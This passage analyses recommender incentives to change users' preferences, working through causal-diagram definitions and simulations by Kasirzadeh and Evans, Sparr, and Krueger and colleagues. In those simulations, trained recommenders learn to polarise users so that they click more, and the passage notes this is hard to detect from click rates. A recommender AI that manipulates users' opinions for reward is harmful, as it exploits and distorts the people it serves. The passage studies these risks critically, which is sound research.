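| First post | Chance of a first click | Chance of a second click, fixed opinion | Expected clicks, fixed opinion | Chance of a second click, influenceable opinion | Expected clicks, influenceable opinion |
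|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Inflaming | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

If the user's opinions are fixed, the recommender does best to show the calm post first, which yields 1.0 expected clicks compared with 0.8 for the inflaming post. If posts can influence the user's opinions, the inflaming post becomes the better first choice, with 1.1 expected clicks compared with 1.0 for the calm one. The user likes the inflaming post less in both models, and the recommender shows it when opinions are influenceable only because it makes the next click more likely.

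When opinions are influenceable, the only optimal policy shows the inflaming post and yields 1.1 expected clicks. If the user saw that post but held the opinion they would have had after a calm one, the chance of a first click would still be 0.3, but the chance of a second would fall to 0.5, for a total of 0.8 expected clicks. Because changing the opinion in this way changes the expected clicks, the definition of an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion is met. When opinions are fixed, the user's opinion is the same after either post, so the same substitution leaves expected clicks at 1.0 and there is no incentive.

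The check also separates the two effects of switching from a calm first post to an inflaming one. The switch directly loses 0.2 clicks, because fewer people click on the inflaming post, but gains 0.3 through the user's opinion, for a net gain of 0.1. Everitt and colleagues note that the definition corresponds to a natural indirect effect in the causation literature, meaning the part of an effect that passes through a given variable.

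Value of control is present even when opinions are fixed. If the recommender could set the user's opinion directly before the second post, it would show the calm post first, make the user inflamed despite it, and expect 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 clicks. No choice of posts achieves this in either model.

Now suppose the user's opinion drifts because of the news, which leaves them inflamed with probability 0.4 by the second post, whatever the first post was. The chance of a second click is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the calm post leads to 1.12 expected clicks and the inflaming one to 0.92. The recommender benefits from the user's anger because it gets more clicks than it would if the user stayed calm. But it has no incentive to cause the anger, and the calm post still leads to 0.2 more expected clicks, the same difference as with fixed opinions.

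Finally, suppose an inflaming post does inflame the user, but the recommender gets no reward for the second click. The calm post then earns 0.5 and the inflaming post 0.3, and substituting a different opinion would leave the reward for the first click unchanged. The recommender again has no incentive to influence the user's opinion, although the user is just as easy to influence as before.

### How strong the effect is

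The path test does not measure the strength of an incentive. In the two-post example, suppose an inflamed user clicks on the second post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. The inflaming post then leads to 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 expected clicks, which is less than the 1.0 from the calm post, so an optimal recommender leaves the user calm. Inflaming the user leads to more expected clicks only when that probability is above 0.7, but the diagram is the same for values above and below 0.7.

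An instrumental control incentive, as formally defined, also does not show that the recommender will inflame users. With the probability at 0.6, the optimal policy shows the calm post and expects 1.0 clicks. If the user had the opinion that an inflaming post would have produced, the total would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The totals differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Its best policy still never inflames anyone, because showing the inflaming post would lose more clicks than the 0.1 gained from an inflamed user.

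Users may also differ in how easily they are inflamed. If the value for inflamed users is again 0.8, but the inflaming post affects only a fraction q of users and the recommender can't tell in advance which ones, showing the post leads to 0.8 + 0.3q expected clicks. This is more than 1.0 only if q is above two thirds, so a post that inflames half of its readers is not worth showing when only one later click is at stake. The calculation would change if more clicks followed.

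An arrow allows an effect without requiring one, so the influenceable diagram includes fixed preferences as the special case where the effect is zero, which makes it the more cautious choice. Leaving out the arrow assumes that recommendations have no effect on what users later like, which is hard to believe of a news feed. But with the arrow included, the path test flags nearly every recommender whose objective counts later clicks, so it doesn't help much in deciding which systems to worry about.

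Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One can apply this definition to a recommender by changing how users react to content, retraining the system and checking whether its recommendations change. In the two-post example, lowering the inflamed user's click probability from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the optimal first post from inflaming to calm. A system that made this switch after retraining would have been choosing posts partly for their effect on opinions. Retraining is necessary because a policy that no longer learns will keep recommending the same things however its users react.

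Researchers can run this experiment in a simulator, but hardly on real people. A single comparison can also miss the dependence, so they would need to try a range of reactions. For example, the inflaming post would still be optimal if the probability were lowered from 0.9 to 0.8.

Kenton and colleagues also show that one diagram can be read in two ways that imply different incentives. The arrows of an ordinary causal influence diagram show which variables affect which, but not whether the *rule* for one variable depends on the rule for another. For example, engineers may fit a recommender's reward formula to data on how users reacted to earlier recommendations. If users had reacted differently, the formula would be different, and so would the policy trained on it, but no arrow in the diagram shows this connection. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only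 if no rule, apart from the agent's own policy, depends on another rule. The four diagrams above meet this condition as long as the reward is simply a count of actual clicks.

### Whether the change is bad for the user

The diagram reveals little about harm. If the inflaming post were a beginner's guitar lesson, and the inflamed user someone who had taken up the guitar, every arrow and number would stay the same, including the 1.1 expected clicks and the incentive on the user's preferences. People would click on the lesson less often than on the alternative, but those who had seen it would be keener on what came next. Most people would object to the recommender that inflames its users but welcome the one that teaches them guitar.

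Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob and the conspiracy theories. If the same mathematical structure describes a different story, the system's influence on Bob can even seem desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine the right standard for judging the system.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so θ covers both what a reader has learned about a tax bill and how angry the reader is about it. Giving knowledge and anger separate nodes would help only a little. If both affect later clicks, both lie on a path from recommendation to reward, so the test flags both, and someone still has to decide which of them the recommender may change.

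Farquhar and colleagues doubt that designers could write this decision into a reward. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a possible example. There may be no ethical ranking of political beliefs, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Even if a good ranking exists, people may not trust the designers to write it down. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore rather remove the incentive to influence preferences than reward a system for producing the right ones.

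But removing the incentive makes users safe only if their preferences are also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a system that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be like this, since most people can think for themselves when influenced from many directions. They regard proving that a system is stable as an open problem.

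Without stability, a recommender can do harm that the path test cannot detect. Suppose people click on the inflaming first post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, and only the first click earns a reward. The recommender then shows the inflaming post because it is more popular, and the user ends up just as inflamed as if inflaming them had increased its reward.

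## User tampering: the definition and the simulation

A path through a preference node shows that a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences, but not that training would produce a recommender that does so. Kasirzadeh and Evans examine a concern they trace to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items partly for their long-term effect on users' beliefs. They define user tampering using the diagram with influenceable preferences, then train a small recommender on simulated users to see whether it tampers. They first posted the work in 2021 and published it in August 2023 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

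### Learnable and exploited tampering

User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ, the user's hidden preferences. Following Everitt and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its expected reward. User tampering is *exploited* if the recommender's learned policy π differs in at least one state from π₀, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

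Learnable tampering means that there is something to gain from changing users' preferences. Despite its name, it is a property of the situation, not of the training. A particular algorithm might still fail to find that gain because the effect is too small or too slow to show up in the data.

Tampering can also be learnable without being exploited. In the earlier example with two posts, suppose an inflamed user clicks on the second post with probability 0.8. The best first post is then the calm one if opinions are fixed and the inflaming one if they can be influenced, so tampering is exploited. If the probability is only 0.6, the recommender opens with the calm post in both cases, so tampering is not exploited, though it arguably remains learnable.

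The definition of exploited tampering uses the fixed-preference model as a comparison case, to show what the recommender would do if it could gain nothing by changing users. Preferences in the comparison can change over time, as long as recommendations don't affect them. If users' real tastes drift on their own, a fair comparison would keep that drift and remove only the influence of recommendations. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, only recommendations change preferences, so removing their influence leaves preferences fixed.

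### The simulated users

The simulation reduces a media platform to three sources of political posts: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. An episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, the recommender picks a source, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on the source. θ consists only of these three click probabilities. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

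Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users, drawing one at random for each episode, and later tested it on four others.

| User | Left-wing posts | Centrist posts | Right-wing posts | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Training |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Training |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Training |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Training |
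| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Training |
| Extremely left | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Later test |
| Extremely right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Later test |
| Left anti-centrist | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Later test |
| Right anti-centrist | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Later test |

These are starting values. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulator updates the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts to

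θ_L(t+1) = min(p · θ_L(t), 0.75),

where p is a random number between 1.01 and 1.10, with an average of 1.055. Left-wing posts have the mirror-image effect on right-wing users. The user doesn't need to click on the opposing post, or even to like anything about it. No other recommendation changes θ, nothing ever brings it back down, and the centrist user's probabilities never change. The cap of 0.75 is there because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for a user to end up clicking on every post from a favoured source. (The formula in their appendix has 1.0 in its place.)

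They modelled this rule on the 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. Under this rule, opposing posts make people's views more extreme, and more extreme views then make them click more on posts from their own side. Bail's finding concerns only the first step. The recommender's reward comes from the second, which is an assumption of the simulation. Since θ is made up of click probabilities, the simulated users have no political views apart from their clicking, and "polarised" just means more likely to click on posts from one's own side.

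The recommender's state is the six counts of posts and clicks described earlier. The recommender keeps a table with a value for every combination of counts and every source it could pick next. There are about 1.9 million combinations over 30 recommendations, which is manageable for a simulation. An industrial recommender could not list all its states, so it would normally use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values.

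Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning because it provably converges towards the optimal policy. Deep Q-learning might settle on a good, harmless policy even if a better one that tampers is available, so they could have learned little from a deep Q-learning recommender that failed to tamper.

The proof of convergence, however, assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the six counts contain almost everything but not the order of events. Suppose a left-wing user has clicked on four left-wing posts and has also seen six right-wing ones. If the clicks came first, they are evidence of a strong initial preference for left-wing posts, but if they came afterwards, they may partly reflect polarisation. The chance of the next click therefore differs between the two cases, even though the counts are the same. This is a version of the problem that Alice and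 Bob illustrated. It probably makes little difference here, but the guarantee of convergence doesn't strictly apply.

### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user and recorded how often it picked each source at each step. With the two left-wing users, the recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks indicated the user's type. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users click on only 10% of the time. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on than at the start.

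The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users, showing them left-wing posts before it settled on right-wing ones. So it had not simply learned that one source raises clicks for everybody. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it several times and got the same strategy each time, with small variations.

The patterns are averages, so individual episodes must have varied more. A strong-left user has a 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 chance of ignoring four left-wing posts in a row, and so looking like a right-wing user. The recommender would often have to revise its guess about the user's politics in the middle of an episode.

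The centrist user was the exception, because the recommender showed no polarising phase and picked sources roughly in proportion to the user's initial preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as further evidence of a sophisticated policy that has learned that its actions cannot change this user. A simpler explanation is that a centrist's preferences never change in the simulator, so opposing posts never led to extra clicks from users with centrist records during training. The best policy for a known centrist would be to show centrist posts every time, since a 0.4 chance of a click is better than a 0.2 chance. The mixture of sources may come from episodes in which the centrist's early clicks looked like those of another type of user.

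Profiling, polarisation and satisfaction also appeared with the four users who were not in the recommender's training. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the policy depends only on the counts, and an extremely left-wing user produces much the same counts as a strong-left one. The new users also responded to opposing posts by the same rule as the training users. A harder test would have included users who become less partisan when they see opposing posts, or who close the app.

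### Why polarising pays in this simulation

A rough calculation from the published numbers explains this strategy. For the strong-left user, showing one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one immediately loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post by an average of 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022. The substitution therefore increases total expected clicks if at least 14 left-wing posts follow, since 14 × 0.022 = 0.308. In an episode of 30 posts, polarising this user is worthwhile only in the first half, and the learned policy switches at about that point.

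We can also estimate how many right-wing posts to show. Suppose the recommender spends eight posts on profiling, four left-wing and four centrist, for an expected 4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 = 2 clicks. It then has 22 posts left. If it shows n right-wing posts followed by 22 − n left-wing ones, it can expect

0.1n + (22 − n) × 0.4 × 1.055ⁿ

more clicks, ignoring the cap and the slight discounting. This comes to 8.8 for n = 0 and reaches its maximum of about 9.4 at n = 7. The best plan after this amount of profiling is therefore seven right-wing posts and then fifteen left-wing ones, which is almost exactly the division into a quarter, a quarter and a half that Kasirzadeh and Evans observed. Seven right-wing posts raise the user's probability of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to about 0.58, so it hardly matters whether the cap is 0.75 or 1.0.

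The numbers in the simulator more or less implied the three phases, but the experiment showed that Q-learning could find the strategy from counts and clicks alone.

On this estimate, tampering raises the expected number of clicks by only 6%, from about 10.8 to 11.4. There would be no gain if opposing posts multiplied the click probability by less than about 1.026 on average. A right-wing post would then lose more expected clicks than it gained, even as the first post shown to a user already known to be strongly left-wing. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not claim that 1.055 is realistic. They wanted an effect that a recommender could learn to use, and say that they did not aim to simulate polarisation accurately.

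The paper's own comparison with two simpler policies also suggests that the trained recommender has a small advantage. One policy picks sources at random throughout. The other, a crude version of a bandit, picks at random for the first ten posts and then always chooses the source with the highest click rate so far in the episode. The bandit-like policy earned about as much total reward as the trained recommender.

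Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training kept arriving at the unsafe policy even though safer ones offered nearly as much reward. Q-learning does favour the option with the higher estimated value, however small the margin. But one could also find the result reassuring, since it suggests that a platform would lose little by ruling out tampering. A deep learner with noisy estimates is also likely to miss such a small margin, which is why Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't use one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which policy is optimal in this simulator than about what an industrial recommender would learn.

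The bandit-like policy is not entirely harmless either. On average, 3.3 of its ten random posts are right-wing, which is enough to raise a strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to about 0.48. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that such a policy makes a few polarising recommendations by chance. The extra clicks that follow make its total reward higher than it would be if users could not be polarised.

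### The missing comparison

Establishing that a recommender exploited tampering, as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, requires training the same recommender on users whose preferences do not change in response to its recommendations. They report no such run. They wrote the rules for the random and bandit-like policies themselves and tested both on users who could be polarised. They infer exploitation from the recommender's strategy, which includes many posts that the user is unlikely to click on but that raise the return on later posts.

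The inference is a good one in this case. If preferences were fixed, showing a right-wing post to a strong-left user would still lose 0.3 expected clicks and would gain only information about the user. A recommender might reasonably do this once or twice to check its initial estimate of the user's preferences, but it is hard to see why it would do so for a quarter of the episode after already spending a quarter on profiling. The centrist user also provides a partial control, since this user's preferences are fixed and the polarising phase is absent.

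Still, it would have been easy to run the proper control, which is to set p to 1, retrain the recommender, and count the right-wing posts it shows to left-wing users in the second quarter of an episode. If it shows almost none, polarisation explains the phase. If it shows a few, one can subtract them to see how much of the phase is profiling. Kasirzadeh and Evans have released their code and a trained recommender, so anyone could run this comparison.

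The run would also help with users for whom the reasoning above is less conclusive. The right anti-centrist, for example, clicks on left-wing posts 20% of the time and right-wing posts 35% of the time. Showing this user a left-wing post loses only half as many expected clicks as showing a right-wing post to a strong-left user, and the user's preferred side is harder to infer from their clicks. More of the apparent polarising might therefore be ordinary uncertainty about which side the user is on.

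### Policy differences that are not tampering

Even with the right comparison, the definition of exploited tampering is too broad. It requires only that two policies differ in some state, which can happen for reasons other than tampering.

One such reason is noise. With 1.9 million possible states, training will visit some rarely or never, and in others two sources will have nearly equal values. Two runs of the same algorithm on the *same* users would almost certainly differ in some states. The small variations that Kasirzadeh and Evans saw between retrainings would therefore count as tampering if the definition were applied literally to a single pair of runs. The definition makes more sense if it compares optimal policies, or how often recommenders show polarising posts over many runs with and without influence.

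A recommender may also change its policy to avoid altering the user. Suppose users see two videos, and click on the first with probability 0.6 if it is shocking and 0.5 if it is calm. If their preferences are fixed, they click on the second with probability 0.5 either way, so opening with the shocking video is better, with 1.1 expected clicks rather than 1.0. Now suppose the shocking video puts people off, so that they click on the second with probability 0.2. Opening with it then yields only 0.8 expected clicks, so the recommender switches to the calm video. Its policy differs from the one it would have learned if preferences were fixed, so by the definition it exploits tampering, even though it leaves users' preferences unchanged.

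The recommender may also just be adapting to a change it caused by accident. It shows a popular cooking video because many people click on it, the user develops a taste for cooking, and the recommender then shows more cooking videos. If the user's preferences were fixed, it would have gone back to football. The policies for fixed and influenceable preferences can therefore differ in what they recommend after the first video, even if neither chose that video for its effect on the user.

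The polarising phase differs from these cases because the recommender gives up clicks now and gets them back only because the user has changed. A narrower definition could require this by covering only policies that include recommendations that would stop being worthwhile if they no longer affected the user's preferences but still provided the same information about the user. The right-wing posts in the second quarter would very probably meet this condition, and the calm video would not meet it if it were replaced by an equally calm video that nobody's preferences depended on. But even the narrower definition would cover the beginner's guitar lesson, so it would not settle whether the user is worse off.

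Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition excludes a side effect on preferences if the recommender would have shown the same posts to users with fixed preferences.

### A second simulation, with beliefs that can move both ways

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as much more abstract than an industrial platform. They think it shows that a recommender can exploit tampering, but is less helpful for understanding what tampering would look like in practice. They suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, longer episodes, more kinds of content, users who also change for reasons unrelated to the platform, and effects closer to those in real people.

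The nearest thing to such a follow-up is a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which uses deep Q-learning, seven categories of political content and episodes of up to 500 recommendations. Sparr separates what users believe from what they click on. Each user has a belief b between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each post has a political bias c on the same scale. With d = c − b for the gap between them, each post shifts the belief by an amount proportional to

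d(1 − d²).

If the gap between a user's belief and a post is smaller than 1, the belief moves towards the post, and if it is larger than 1, the belief moves away. A user at −0.3 who sees a post at 0.2 has a gap of 0.5 and moves to the right. The same user shown a post at 0.9 has a gap of 1.2 and moves to the left. The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans included only movement away from the post.

Sparr's users are also harder to influence. The size of the shift depends on how engaged the user is, which starts at zero and grows with each click, so the recommender needs some clicks before it can influence anyone. Users who see too many posts they don't want to click on may leave for good, and the recommender loses a point when they do. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users never leave, even though a strong-left user has a 48% chance of ignoring all of seven right-wing posts in a row.

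Sparr tested five recommenders on the same 1,000 users. One untrained recommender picks at random, and another samples for 25 posts, then sticks with the category with the highest click rate so far. The remaining three learned from different rewards.

| Recommender | Clicks that earn a reward in training | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not trained | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written baseline | Not trained | 61% | 20% |
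| Click-maximising | All clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising | Far-left and far-right posts only | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising | Lean-left, centrist and lean-right posts only | 51% | 23% |

The click-maximising recommender is the one to compare with Kasirzadeh and Evans's, because it gets the same reward for a click on any post. It did not reproduce their result. It profiled users and gave them content close to what they already believed, much as the hand-written baseline did, and the average shift in belief was low. Beliefs clustered around −0.5 on the left and 0.25 on the right, with fewer people at the extremes, but they also clustered under the baseline, which does no planning. The clustering looks like a side effect of repeatedly showing people one category of content, which pulls their beliefs towards the middle of that category.

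Sparr calls this the "no manipulation" recommender and says that it has no incentive to shift preferences. By the path test this is wrong, because the diagram admits the incentive, as it does for Kasirzadeh and Evans. More likely, the recommender had very little to gain from shifting them. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief, and there are posts to suit every belief. A user at −0.5 yields about as many clicks as a user at −0.2, provided each gets suitable content, so moving someone from one to the other gains almost nothing. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a polarised user yields more clicks than an unpolarised one, because they are more likely to click on their favourite source.

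I think this difference matters more than the choice between tabular and deep Q-learning, but the two simulations differ in too many ways for me to be sure.

 

For the other two trained recommenders, some user beliefs were worth more than others. The polarising recommender earned a reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, so moderate users were worth little to it until their beliefs changed. It started by showing people on the moderate left or right content that suited them, which raised their engagement, and then moved on to more extreme posts. Most users ended up near −0.8 or 0.8. It was least successful with centrists, whose beliefs had to shift furthest, and nearly half of them left. The depolarising recommender moved most people to around −0.25 or 0.25, with a smaller group near 0, and was least successful with users at the extremes.

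These results show that deep Q-learning can find strategies that change users over many steps, at least in a simulator and with a reward that makes the change worthwhile. They also show that such a strategy can be hard to detect from the click rate alone. The polarising recommender had a click rate of 59%, compared with 60% for the one that left most users roughly unchanged.

Sparr intended the thesis as a warning about designers who set out to manipulate users. Sparr does not claim that any platform does this or that current methods would make it possible. The simulation uses no data from real users, and Sparr expects real signals to be far noisier. One experiment left for later would make clicks rarer and shifts in belief smaller until a recommender can no longer learn to manipulate anyone.

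## How planning horizon and training decide whether tampering pays

Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, Sparr trained a recommender on the total reward from a whole episode, and in both cases that choice mattered as much as how the simulated users reacted. A recommender gains from showing a post that changes what a user likes only if its training credits that post with the later clicks. How far the credit reaches depends on the planning horizon (the number of steps whose rewards count) and the discount factor γ.

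### The break-even point

Suppose a recommender already knows that a user clicks on posts from their own side with probability 0.4 and on opposing posts with probability 0.1. Each opposing post multiplies the first probability by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75, and nothing lowers it. These are the numbers for the strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, except that the multiplier here is always 1.1, the top of the range they randomly draw it from.

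As before, showing an opposing post in place of an own-side one immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it now raises the chance of a click on every later own-side post by 0.04. The swap therefore increases total expected clicks if more than 0.3/0.04 = 7.5 own-side posts follow, which requires an episode of at least nine posts. Over eight posts, opening with one opposing post yields 0.1 + 7 × 0.44 = 3.18 expected clicks, compared with 3.20 for own-side posts alone. Over nine posts, the totals are 3.62 with the opposing post and 3.60 without it.

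With more posts to come, the recommender does best to open with more opposing posts, and it gains more by doing so.

| Posts in the episode | Expected clicks, own-side posts only | Best number of opposing posts to open with | Expected clicks with that opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 1 | 3.62 |
| 12 | 4.80 | 3 | 5.09 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 6 | 10.52 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 7 | 17.95 |

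The user is the same in every row. Over 30 posts, seven opposing posts raise the click probability to its maximum, and the total is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks, about 50% more than from own-side posts alone.

A discount factor works in much the same way when the sequence of posts never ends. Own-side posts alone are then worth 0.4/(1 − γ), and one opposing post followed by own-side posts is worth 0.1 + 0.44γ/(1 − γ). The second is larger when 0.34γ > 0.3, which means γ must be above about 0.88. This matches the earlier condition because the weights on all later posts, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, total more than 7.5 exactly when γ is above that value. At γ = 0.5 the later weights total 1, so a post that loses 0.3 clicks is worth showing only if it permanently raises the click probability by more than 0.3.

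With Kasirzadeh and Evans's average multiplier of 1.055, the threshold for γ in an endless sequence rises to about 0.93. If they had stopped each episode after 14 posts instead of 30, the best policy for a user known to be strongly left-wing would have included no polarising.

### Effects that fade

The break-even point also depends on how long the change in the user lasts. Suppose the increase shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous size after each later post. The total gain from one opposing post is then at most 0.04(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 0.04/(1 − δ), which exceeds the initial loss of 0.3 only if δ is above about 0.87. If the effect fades by more than about 13% per post, a single opposing post never recovers the initial loss, however long the horizon. In the earlier numerical example of Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, the user's opinion lost over 60% of its shift in the first step without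 a click.

Carroll and colleagues analyze the case where a particular action can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. This holds whatever the initial loss, because a fixed loss becomes negligible when spread over enough steps. In their example, Bob's first exposure to conspiracy theories loses 100 points and each later one earns 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is worthwhile once the horizon is at least three steps.

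### What a myopic recommender still changes

A recommender trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation has no incentive to change users' preferences for later gain. A short horizon also limits which kinds of influence a system can discover. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence that takes N steps cannot occur within the horizon of a system trained on fewer than N steps.

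But a system with a short horizon also ignores long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which increases engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system with a horizon of one step always shows it, whereas one with a longer horizon may learn that the loss of trust reduces engagement more than the clickbait increases it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

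Carroll and colleagues count the lost trust as the result of an incentive for influence. By their definition, a system has such an incentive if every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Under the definition of an instrumental control incentive, the same loss is only a side effect, because the myopic system gains nothing from it.

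Myopic recommenders can also change users through feedback loops, in which recommendations shape preferences, preferences shape clicks, and clicks shape the next recommendations. Jiang and colleagues studied such loops in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), which Kasirzadeh and Evans cite as having a causal structure similar to their own diagram. These loops don't require planning. In an invented example, a user clicks on cycling videos with probability 0.40 and cooking videos with probability 0.39. Each cycling video the user sees raises the first probability by 0.01, and each cooking video raises the second by 0.02. A myopic recommender shows a cycling video every time because the user is more likely to click on it. After twenty videos, the probability is 0.60 for cycling and still 0.39 for cooking.

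The recommender has changed this user's tastes a good deal without giving up any immediate expected clicks. A long-horizon recommender would have shifted the user's tastes toward cooking instead, because twenty cooking videos would have yielded 11.6 expected clicks and twenty cycling videos yield only 9.9. A drift in users' tastes is poor evidence of tampering, since a recommender that doesn't plan ahead can also cause one.

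Recommendations can also narrow when nobody's tastes have changed, because the feedback loop can run through the training data alone. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a simulation from Chen and colleagues' 2019 paper about YouTube's recommender. Ten items have fixed rewards from 1 to 10, and an old policy showed the worst items most often. A learner that trains on the old policy's log without correcting for this learns to recommend each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. It therefore favours items 5 and 6 and shows the best item only a third as often as either. Weighting each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old policy's, fixes the problem.

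### Who uses the system and what each user likes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coin the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that a learning algorithm's behaviour causes in the data the algorithm receives. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the system or what existing users like.

Statisticians call a change in who arrives *covariate shift* and a change in how a given person responds *concept shift*. Krueger and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. The outlet's click rate may rise even though no reader has changed their mind. For concept shift, they cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story once are more likely to believe it the next time, which presumably makes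 them more interested in similar stories. Only concept shift runs through the preference node, so only it can be user tampering. A diagram would need another node, for whether a user comes back, to represent the moderates leaving the outlet.

Whether a recommender benefits from driving people away depends on whether its objective is a rate or a total. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors click with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.2. If the second group leaves, clicks per visitor rise from 0.35 to 0.5, but total clicks fall from 350 to 250. A recommender scored on its click rate, or on how accurately it predicts clicks, can therefore benefit from losing users who would raise the score of a recommender judged on total clicks.

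### How selection can undo myopia

Krueger and colleagues show that even if a recommender is made myopic by setting γ to 0 or training it only to predict the next click, the rest of the training process can bring back the longer horizon. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a particular learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Myopia hides the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, so a different training method may reveal it.

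They test population-based training, which engineers use to tune learning algorithms automatically. Several learners train in parallel. After every interval of T steps, an outer loop ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may optimize only for the current step, but the outer loop ranks it by its performance at the end of the interval. A learner that happened to make its users more predictable during the interval will therefore score better and be copied more.

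Krueger and colleagues look for this effect in two problems simple enough that a learner able to pick up the incentive almost certainly would. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but makes the next guess easier. In the other problem, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates averages 0, but with γ = 0 the agent should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for reward later, as a recommender does when it shows an opposing post.

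Ordinary myopic learners almost never did this in either problem. With population-based training they often did, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though the reward and discount factor were the same. Krueger and colleagues then replaced the outer loop with one that used a different algorithm to maximise the sum of rewards over the interval. Cooperation still appeared, but only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the outer loop had lengthened the horizon.

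Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step, so it must also work in another way. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it exploits a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is now receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a plain Q-learner with γ = 0, because it doesn't observe its previous move and only averages the rewards that followed each action. When Krueger and colleagues set up the start to favour cooperation, the Q-learner learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that setup, it always defected.

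The correlation could matter for recommenders that cannot observe a user's mood. If a system mostly shows angry posts to people angered by earlier posts, angry posts will have a high average click rate partly because of who sees them. A myopic system could then keep choosing angry posts even when a calm one would get more clicks from the same reader.

Krueger and colleagues also test a remedy, *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one makes a sacrifice, the next to arrive benefits. Selection then no longer favours the learner that made the sacrifice. In both small problems, swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, and none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

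### The content-recommendation experiment

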